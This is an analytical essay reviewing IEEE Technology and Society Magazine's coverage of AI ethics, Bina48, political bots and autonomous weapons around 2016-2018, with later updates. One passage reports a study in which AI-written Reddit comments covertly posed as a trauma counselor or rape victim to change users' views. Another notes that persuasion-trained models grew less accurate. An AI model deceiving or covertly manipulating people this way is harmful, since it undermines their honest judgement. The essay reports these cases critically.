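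Neither conclusion follows from inscrutability alone. Engineers can test how a machine they don't understand behaves, and they can cut its power unless it resists or people have come to depend on it. Such tests are needed even if values are built in early, because nobody can confirm that the values are there by inspecting a system nobody understands. Havens chose the right problem, because the leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, and researchers can now trace some but far from all of their internal workings.

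Havens preferred inverse reinforcement learning, a method that came from Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook. Russell's example was a robot that is told to cook dinner, finds the fridge empty and puts the cat in the oven. A person would know that the order came with many unstated limits. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer sets a goal, as a reward, and the program learns how to achieve it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program starts from people's behavior and works out which goals would best explain it. Havens wrongly described this as observing how autonomous systems respond to people, when it is the system that observes people.

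Elsewhere in his article, Havens describes an experiment by AJung Moon, a robotics researcher who used an online discussion of a delivery robot waiting for an elevator to find out what people considered acceptable. He asks how the robot should behave in a country that treats women as second-class citizens. A machine that learned its values by watching people there could learn to treat women the same way. Watching more carefully also doesn't always reveal a person's goal, because several goals can explain the same action.

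IEEE was trying to turn this kind of discussion into guidance. In the month the issue appeared, it released *Ethically Aligned Design*, a document on human wellbeing and autonomous systems, for public discussion, according to its *Archived Content* (2016). Havens (2017) returned to the subject in *The Fleeting Opportunity to Create our Values by Design*, which asked readers to write down ten values and prove that they lived by them daily.

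### Bina48

Pringle contributed an interview with Bina48, a talking robot that the Terasem Movement Foundation modeled on Bina Rothblatt, the wife of the foundation's founder, Martine Rothblatt. The contents list in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) marks it as refereed, which is unusual for an interview. In the online version, *Love, Philosophy, and Processors* (2017), Pringle reports that the robot told her it was alive, had feelings and wished it could get out into the garden. She knew it was "just wires and circuits" but hoped it would get its wish.

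She also describes where the answers came from. The foundation filmed interviews with Bina Rothblatt about her memories, attitudes and beliefs, and put the transcripts in a database with keywords. When someone speaks to the robot, its software searches this database and another of small talk for a reply likely to be relevant. If it finds nothing good enough, it searches the internet.

This explanation undermines the interview's more dramatic moments. A woman who likes gardening could have supplied the sentences about gardening, and the software needed only to match them to a question. The statement "I have deep feelings" is therefore no evidence that the robot has any. The software also did not always find a good match, and Pringle needed ten attempts to get an answer about Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Current chatbots compose new sentences instead of retrieving stored ones, but they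 learn to do so from human writing, so a similar doubt applies to what they say about their feelings.

Pringle's remarks about the people who build robots have held up better. At a 2012 conference on machine intelligence, where she was one of very few women, several men mistook her for Ramona, a chatbot developed by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. She argued that men were designing most of the machines that looked and sounded like women, and asked whose lives and values those machines reflected.

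### What people in Japan would hand over

The most systematic evidence in the issue was a survey reported in *Future Relations between Humans and Artificial Intelligence*. Ema, Akiya and colleagues (2016) asked people in Japan how far machines should take over eight activities during the next ten years. They included science fiction writers among the respondents because many AI researchers had said science fiction influenced them.

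*Relationships between humans and machines*, a conference paper by Ema, gives the details. In the first week of December 2015, the team collected 801 usable answers through mailing lists, social media and leaflets. Of these, 110 came from AI researchers, 112 from researchers in the social sciences and humanities, 79 from policy makers and funders, 45 from science fiction writers and other creative workers, and 455 from other scientists and engineers. A survey company added 500 members of the public. The questionnaire described "intelligent machines and systems," such as self-driving cars and phone services that give advice, and avoided the term "artificial intelligence." Ema wanted to know how people and machines would share work, because earlier surveys had mostly been about when machines would replace people.

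For each activity, respondents chose between leaving it to humans alone, using machines as tools, letting machines lead under human supervision, and relying on machines almost completely. They were most willing to delegate driving, disaster prevention and military work, and wanted people to keep creative work and decisions about marriage or jobs. They disagreed most about driving, which about 10 percent of the public would leave almost entirely to machines, compared with about 40 percent of AI researchers and creative workers. In *Automated driving, nursing, disaster prevention*, Ema, Akiya and colleagues (2016) report a second round, held in February 2016, that added company researchers and people in law, the media and religion.

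Expertise may not explain all of the large gap over driving. Men made up 88 percent of the AI researchers and half of the public sample, and 90 percent of the researchers had been to graduate school, compared with 6 percent of the public. Only 64 replies came from the Japanese AI society's list of about 4,300. The team called the study preliminary, and it is most useful for identifying disagreements to investigate.

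Respondents tended to think that people should consider ethical and social questions when a technology reached practical use. Havens, in the same issue, thought that would be too late. AI researchers also tended to believe that experts should decide the direction of research.

The ten years are now over. Driverless taxis operate in some cities, but people still do most of the driving, while programs that write, draw and compose have spread quickly through the creative work that respondents wanted to keep. Caution remains in Japan. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* describes public opinion there as strikingly pessimistic in 2025. In a poll that Jiji Press published in August 2026, *1 in 4 Believes AI Could Replace Friends, Family*, 65 percent did not expect AI to replace friends or family. The questions in these polls differed from Ema's, so the results cannot show a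 trend.

### Wiener and secrecy

Michael had little sympathy for the idea that experts should decide. The June 2017 issue, which also contains her editorial on bots, honored the mathematician Norbert Wiener. He founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Michael wrote the issue's introduction, *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* (2017), with Heather Love, a scholar of English, and the sociologist Judy Wajcman.

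During the Second World War, Wiener worked on a prototype automatic anti-aircraft gun. After Hiroshima he changed his mind about such work. In a 1947 public letter he wrote that "to provide scientific information is not a necessarily innocent act," and he refused to share ideas that might help someone bomb defenseless people. In 1949 he warned Walter Reuther, the head of the American auto workers' union, that automation could cause mass unemployment. He also turned down Defense Department money. Michael, Love and Wajcman wrote that he lost recognition as a result, while military funding helped others build up the field he had founded.

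They used his example to attack secrecy. Governments, large companies and a scientific elite make the important decisions about military technology behind closed doors, they argued, and products of that work, such as satellite navigation and drones, later reach the public. By then it is easy to enjoy the convenience and forget the system behind it. They offered five questions for engineers, entrepreneurs and teachers:

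1. Who is shaping the direction and purposes of new technology?
2. What motivates them?
3. How are they shaping society?
4. How can other people gain more influence over the decisions?
5. How do government and industry tell the public what is happening?

The fourth question matters most, because people could answer the other four in full and still have no power to change anything. The list also omits the question of whether to do the work at all, which Wiener answered for himself. Michael had given the same answer about implants nine months earlier.

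Wiener is difficult to cite against secrecy because in his 1947 letter he defended withholding information, in this case from the military. In his autobiography he wrote that he had moved from "the greatest secrecy" to "the greatest publicity," but he meant publicity about the possibilities and dangers of automation. A scientist can consistently warn the public about a weapon while refusing to explain how to build it. Michael, Love and Wajcman quoted both statements without drawing this distinction. A demand for transparency in AI needs the distinction because some details that would help outsiders judge a system would also help criminals misuse it.

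### Who should check the companies?

The introduction ends with AI. Facebook, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon had formed a partnership on its ethical problems, and Michael, Love and Wajcman complained that the members of this "internal" ethics board and the companies' activities were "shrouded in mystery." They thought the companies assumed they knew best and could regulate themselves. They wrote that without much more transparency and a larger role for outside experts and the public, nobody could ensure that the technology served society.

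The part of this criticism about secret membership was unfair. The five companies had founded the Partnership on AI, which by January 2017 had published the names of its board, including members from the American Civil Liberties Union and the University of California, Berkeley. The complaint better fits the ethics board that Google promised when it bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014.

There is also a good case for self-regulation. A company's staff see a system first and know most about how it works. They can change a product in days, while a law takes years and may describe technology no longer in use. An internal reviewer can examine dangerous details without publishing them, as Wiener would have wanted. Customers may leave a company that harms them. Even the IEEE initiative that the three authors praised came from a body of engineers, many of whom work for the industry.

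But the attack of October 2016 shows where this argument fails. Most people who bought the insecure cameras did not notice the infection, so the manufacturers had little to fear from them. The damage fell on Dyn and on users of other companies' sites. When a product harms strangers, its manufacturer can act sensibly in its own interest and still not fix the problem. An internal ethics team may notice it, but the company can overrule the team. It is therefore sensible to keep internal review and add someone whom the company cannot overrule.

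Outside scrutiny of AI companies is now much more extensive than in 2017, though much of it still depends on their consent. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against "blind spots" as one reason for external testing. In June 2026, however, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. The month before, METR (2026) had published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It also published an updated review that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models without the companies' consent, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide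 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

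## Political bots, robots and the change of editor

Michael's editorial in the June 2017 issue was about political bots, whose operators usually stay hidden. She adapted it from an article she had published in *The Conversation* that January.

In *Bots Trending Now*, Michael (2017) defined a bot as a program that does highly repetitive work by automatically gathering or posting information according to a set of algorithms. Some bots also write new content and interact with other users as a person would. They may do this openly or covertly, and people use them to answer customers, spread propaganda, silence activists or publicize censorship.

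Michael wrote that bots "are not neutral" because they always have an "underlying intent" to benefit or harm. A program that reposts messages has no intentions, so the claim makes sense only for the people behind it, who she thought hold the power. The claim is true of those people but not very informative, since people release almost every program for some purpose. It also doesn't cover harm that a bot's makers didn't intend. In March 2016, for example, Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and withdrew it within a day, after users had prompted it to post racist abuse.

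Michael was right to look for the people operating the bots. *Bots, #StrongerIn, and #Brexit* (Howard and Kollanyi, 2016) described an automated account that had long posted pro-Palestinian messages until someone apparently repurposed it to support Britain's exit from the European Union. The account's politics depended on who was running it, whatever bias its developer had built in.

She also wrote that bots "are said to pass the Turing Test" if the people they talk to don't notice what they are. Alan Turing's 1950 test is harder, because the interrogator knows that one of two hidden respondents is a machine and tries to work out which. Programs can now pass this test too. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted for five minutes with a human and a machine. When the machine was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, they picked it as the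 human 73 percent of the time.

### The 19 million bots

The editorial's most striking claim is that about 19 million bot accounts tweeted for Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton in the week before the 2016 US election. Michael accurately repeated the figure from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Resource for Understanding Political Bots* (2016), but that source was wrong. A day earlier, the same research project had released a data memo, *Bots and Automation over Twitter during the U.S. Election*, in which Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley (2016) reported collecting 19.4 million tweets from 3.7 million accounts, of which 4,160 were highly automated. Someone almost certainly mistook the number of tweets for the number of accounts when summarizing the memo.

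Michael had a reason to be suspicious, because the article she cited next, from MIT Technology Review, put the number of bots at 400,000. That estimate came from Bessi and Ferrara (2016), in *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion*. The two studies worked differently:

| | Kollanyi and colleagues | Bessi and Ferrara |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2016 | November 1 to 9 | September 16 to October 21, with gaps |
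| Tweets | 18.9 million analyzed | 20.7 million |
| Accounts | 3.7 million | 2.8 million |
| Test for a bot | At least 50 election tweets a day | Software score above 0.5 |
| Likely bots | 4,160 | 7,183 found, about 400,000 estimated |
| Their share of tweets | 18 percent | 19 percent |

The two studies give similar estimates of how much of the traffic was automated but differ almost a hundredfold on the number of accounts. Kollanyi and colleagues acknowledged that their threshold misses bots that post less often and catches some people who post very often. Bessi and Ferrara's software used features such as posting habits and whether the profile was still the default one. They ran it on only the 50,000 most active accounts and assumed that the other 2.7 million contained about the same proportion of bots. Since bots post more than people do, the most active accounts probably contain an unusually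 high proportion of them, so their estimate of 400,000 bots is probably too high. Neither study supports a figure in the millions.

### Brexit and the other countries

Michael wrote that before the British referendum of June 2016 researchers had discovered automated accounts "swaying votes," and that 54 percent of accounts favored Leave and 20 percent Remain. The percentages came from Howard and Kollanyi, who had counted uses of hashtags rather than accounts, so one person could be counted many times. Of 1.8 million uses of the 25 hashtags they followed, 54 percent were of hashtags associated with Leave, 20 percent with Remain and 26 percent with neither side. Their sample ended on June 12, eleven days before the vote, and they wrote that the influence of bots on public sentiment was difficult to judge.

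She also reported accurately that fewer than 1 percent of the accounts sent about half a million of the week's 1.5 million tweets, but it is easy to misread this as a count of bot tweets. Howard and Kollanyi stated that most of these accounts were not bots. Heavily automated accounts produced 14 percent of all the tweets, 15.1 percent of those with only Remain hashtags and 14.7 percent of those with only Leave hashtags. Leave had more automated tweets because it had more tweets overall.

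Michael overstated this study, and so did *Characterizing Long-Running Political Phenomena on Social Media* (2019), which attributes almost a third of all the referendum content to political bots. The paper also cites better evidence of coordination. Marco Bastos and Dan Mercea found a network of 13,493 accounts that retweeted highly partisan news and disappeared soon after the vote.

Michael's Australian example gives two figures for fake followers that conflict unless they date from different times. On the night of August 10, 2013, the Twitter following of Tony Abbott, then leader of the opposition, jumped from 157,000 to 198,000. His party blamed an outsider with a spambot. Michael cited an unofficial audit that rated 95 percent of his 203,000 followers as fake, and wrote that two monitoring tools had verified it. But by her account the tools rated 41 percent of his latest 50,000 followers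 as fake. Even if every earlier follower had been fake, the overall share would be about 85 percent.

Michael reported that the Chinese government fabricated 488 million social media comments a year. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, who made that estimate, lowered it to 448 million in their 2017 paper and attributed the comments to government employees. Michael treated bots as secondary in the Chinese case, so it is more an example of propaganda than of automation.

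Syria is her best example. During the 2011 uprising, protesters used the hashtag #Syria to reach the outside world. Accounts run by a Bahraini company then flooded it every few minutes with material such as pretty photographs of the country. Readers looking for news of the protests had to scroll past the photographs to find it. The flooding could therefore do harm without changing anyone's mind, and studies of persuasion would not detect that kind of harm.

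### Can automated accounts change minds?

Michael wrote that the American bots "are said to have swayed public opinion." Neither study of the 2016 election measured whether they had, and *On the Robustness of Democratic Electoral Processes to Computational Propaganda* (2023) describes the true effect on past elections as hard to measure. Gregory Eady and colleagues came closest in 2023, when they compared American survey respondents' potential exposure to Russian influence accounts on Twitter in 2016 with changes in the respondents' opinions. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and the researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. People ran many of those accounts by hand, so the result doesn't cover all bots, but it counts against the editorial's assumption that false messages sway whoever sees them.

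The bots of 2016 mostly repeated other people's messages, but current AI models can argue, and experiments since 2025 have found that they do it well. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had Americans talk with a chatbot before the 2024 election. A chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and experiments in Canada and Poland found effects of around 10 points. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 percent, more than personalizing its messages did. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

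Participants in these experiments had agreed to have a conversation, unlike a voter scrolling through a feed. A test closer to Michael's subject took place on Reddit, where researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than a thousand AI-written comments in a forum for people who want their views challenged. Some of the accounts posed as a trauma counselor or a rape victim. In a draft circulated in 2025, the researchers reported that the comments were three to six times as successful as those of human users, but they decided not to publish after an outcry over the deception. The forum's members wanted to be challenged, so the result may not apply elsewhere. Still, Michael's warning about covert persuasion fits the technology of 2026 better than it fitted the retweeting accounts she was writing about.

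She mentioned politicians' calls for ethical conduct, regulation and criminal penalties without choosing among them. Since July 2019, California has prohibited people from using a bot to influence a vote if they intend to deceive others about whether it is a bot. This law fits her view that the operator is responsible, but enforcing it requires identifying the operator.

### Robots in March 2018

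The magazine's March 2018 issue covered physical robots as well as bots. Michael had stepped down as editor by then, but she guest-edited the issue with Ramona Pringle and two scholars of law and technology, Diana Bowman of Arizona State University and Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University. *IEEE Robotics and Automation Magazine* ran its own special issue on robots and ethics that month. According to the contents page in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018), the societies behind the two magazines gave their members free electronic access to each other's issue.

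The guest editors' introduction in *Robots and Socio-Ethical Implications* (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2018) takes its theme from John Havens, who had complained that people expect AI to be "our destroyer or our savior." He preferred the term "extended intelligence," and the editors suggested "Human-Enhanced Robotics" as their equivalent but did not define it. They accepted papers on both benefits and harms and wanted them read side by side.

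This is a sensible way to choose papers, and it suits technologies that do some good and some harm. It is less useful for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a government should deploy a weapon. It also cannot establish that the extreme outcomes are unlikely, which requires evidence. The introduction was less balanced when it stated that bots had "dramatically impacted political attitudes," a stronger claim than Michael had made nine months before, and no better supported.

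The editors were skeptical about the robots of 2018. They wrote that Boston Dynamics' robots could run over rough ground and get up after a fall, but "still lack common sense, basic communication skills, and emotional intelligence." They thought an all-purpose robot was a long way off and recalled a joking 1946 newspaper headline about how ENIAC, an early electronic computer, would not mind the baby yet.

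The remark about communication is now out of date. Language models converse fluently, and in March 2025 Google DeepMind introduced a model that let robots follow spoken instructions and handle objects that were not in their training. Katja Schlegel and colleagues found in 2025 that six language models averaged 81 percent on standard tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56 percent for people. Those tests measure the ability to pick a suitable response, not the capacity to feel. The doubt about all-purpose robots lasted longer. When the company 1X began taking orders for a household humanoid in October 2025, it planned for human operators to guide the robot remotely through chores it had not yet learned.

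### The case for banning autonomous weapons

One article in the issue, Guersenzvaig's (2018) *Autonomous weapon systems*, did take a side, arguing that weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention should be banned before armies deploy them. He based his argument on the principle of discrimination (or distinction), which requires fighters to tell combatants from civilians. The principle is part of both just war theory and international humanitarian law.

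Following the roboticist Noel Sharkey, Guersenzvaig gave three reasons why machines could not do this. Their sensors might recognize a human being but little more. Nobody had a definition of "civilian" precise enough to code. And machines did not understand context, which often determines whether a person holding something is a threat. He concluded that autonomous weapons would not minimize harm to civilians, and that prohibiting them was both the sound general rule and the cautious one.

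The law treats some weapons as illegal in themselves and others as illegal only in certain uses. A biological weapon is illegal in itself because the infection can spread from a soldier to anyone. A rifle is lawful, though shooting prisoners with it is a crime. The military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher put autonomous weapons in the same category as rifles. They imagined an attack on a tank formation in a remote part of a desert, with no civilians present. A machine that could not recognize civilians would endanger none there, so this inability would make it illegal to use on a busy road but not everywhere.

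Guersenzvaig answered that the example assumes a battlefield whose boundaries and occupants are known in advance. An offensive autonomous weapon roams in search of targets, and the fighting moves too, so nobody can guarantee that the weapon will encounter only tanks. He conceded that software could already recognize uniforms, but predicted that an enemy facing such weapons would stop wearing uniforms, which would put civilians in more danger.

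Guersenzvaig's answer holds for a weapon that may go anywhere, but makers can restrict a weapon to a set area and a few minutes of flight, and operators can check the area first. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the principle limits when, where and how armies may use autonomous weapons, but cannot support a "blanket" prohibition of existing or near-future ones. That seems right as a reading of the principle alone. Guersenzvaig's appeal to general rules is more convincing. Limits on area and time are hard for outsiders to verify and easy for a commander to relax in a losing battle, so a complete ban might protect more civilians even if some uses would have been harmless.

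The other weakness of his case is that it depends on what machines could not do in 2018. He used an example from Facebook's chief technology officer, who said that a computer could not tell from a photograph whether a sausage pizza was vegetarian. Ordinary chatbots can now do that. Recognizing a fighter out of uniform or a soldier trying to surrender is far harder, but his argument gets weaker as machines improve, unlike the objection that no machine can bear responsibility for a killing. In December 2019 the magazine printed a rival proposal, under which manufacturers and the armed forces would have to certify, to international standards, that such weapons were safe and secure against hacking. Certification has the advantage that it can be made stricter or looser as the machines change.

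Governments have adopted neither solution internationally. The 128 states in the UN convention on certain conventional weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The convention works by consensus, and Russia rejected the word "negotiate," according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The states settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of uncertain legal status. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* that the talks will continue until 2028.

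### Pitt takes over

The March 2018 issue was also Jeremy Pitt's first as editor. He had co-written "Drones Humanus" for the magazine four years earlier. Bowman and Roba Abbas of Wollongong joined or rejoined his board of associate editors, and Terri Bookman stayed with the magazine. Abbas had helped Michael put together the final draft of the bots editorial.

Pitt's opening editorial, "One at a Time, and All at Once," is mostly about parkrun, the free weekly runs that volunteers organize in public parks, which he used as an example of collective action. He then listed five qualities that made the magazine distinctive. It covered how technology is intertwined with ethics and human values. It encouraged engineers to consider whether they should build something as well as whether they could. It let researchers advocate a position if they supported it with evidence. It crossed disciplines, and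 it promoted positive thinking, by which he meant proposals such as design guidelines and policy recommendations.

Michael had already been doing much of this. Her refusal to work on a standard for implants answered "should we?", and the guest editors of the robots issue came from engineering, law and media. Her record on evidence is mixed. The street interviews about cameras in Canada and the Japanese survey on AI met Pitt's standard, but her bots editorial argued a strong position from figures she had not traced to their origin. Positive thinking was probably her weakest point. The magazine published practical proposals under her, but in her own editorials she was usually better at describing a danger than at saying what a legislature or an engineer should do about it.

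### A second journal, and the magazine after 2017

Michael's next project for SSIT was a journal with more room for research. John Impagliazzo, the society's vice president of publications, had wanted one since 2014, and in 2016, while Michael was still editing the magazine, the society put her in charge of the proposal. *Celebrating the First Four Years of IEEE TTS* describes a five-step approval process at IEEE, followed in 2018 by a survey of potential readers, which IEEE requires for any new periodical. The board also had to weigh the cost, a serious concern for a small society. *IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society* published its first issue in March 2020, with Michael as founding editor-in-chief and IEEE's robotics and computer societies as co-sponsors. Abbas became co-editor in May 2023.

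The founders built the journal on ten "pillars." Several resemble Pitt's list, including the "should we do this?" question, work across disciplines and advocacy backed by scholarship. The main difference from the magazine is that every article in the Transactions must use or develop theory. The pillars also call for primary sources. An author who checked the figure of 19 million bots against the data memo would have found that it referred to tweets.

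The Transactions published 112 articles in its first four years, and its annual page budget rose from 192 to 352. IEEE indexed 36 of the articles under "AI" and 37 under "ethics".

The magazine also turned toward AI. Its December 2021 issue covered "soft law" for AI, meaning guidelines, standards and other rules that courts don't directly enforce, a subject related to Michael's concerns about standards committees. The researchr index for the 2023 volume includes Stefan Sarkadi's "Deceptive AI and Society" and a paper by Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis on whether explaining an AI system makes people trust it. Ketra Schmitt's first editorial as editor-in-chief, *A Social Technical Journey to SSIT* (2024), went online that April, and a special issue on AI and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals followed in June. In *Introducing the Editorial Board Part I*, the board acknowledged that much of the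 magazine's recent content was about AI, but said the magazine had held the same discussions about many earlier technologies.

Michael kept returning to her old subjects in the Transactions. *In the Special Issues*, by Michael, Carvalko and colleagues, introduced a double issue. Half of it covered generative AI and the law. The other half, led by former SSIT president Clinton Andrews, covered the unintended consequences of AI and related technologies such as biometrics.
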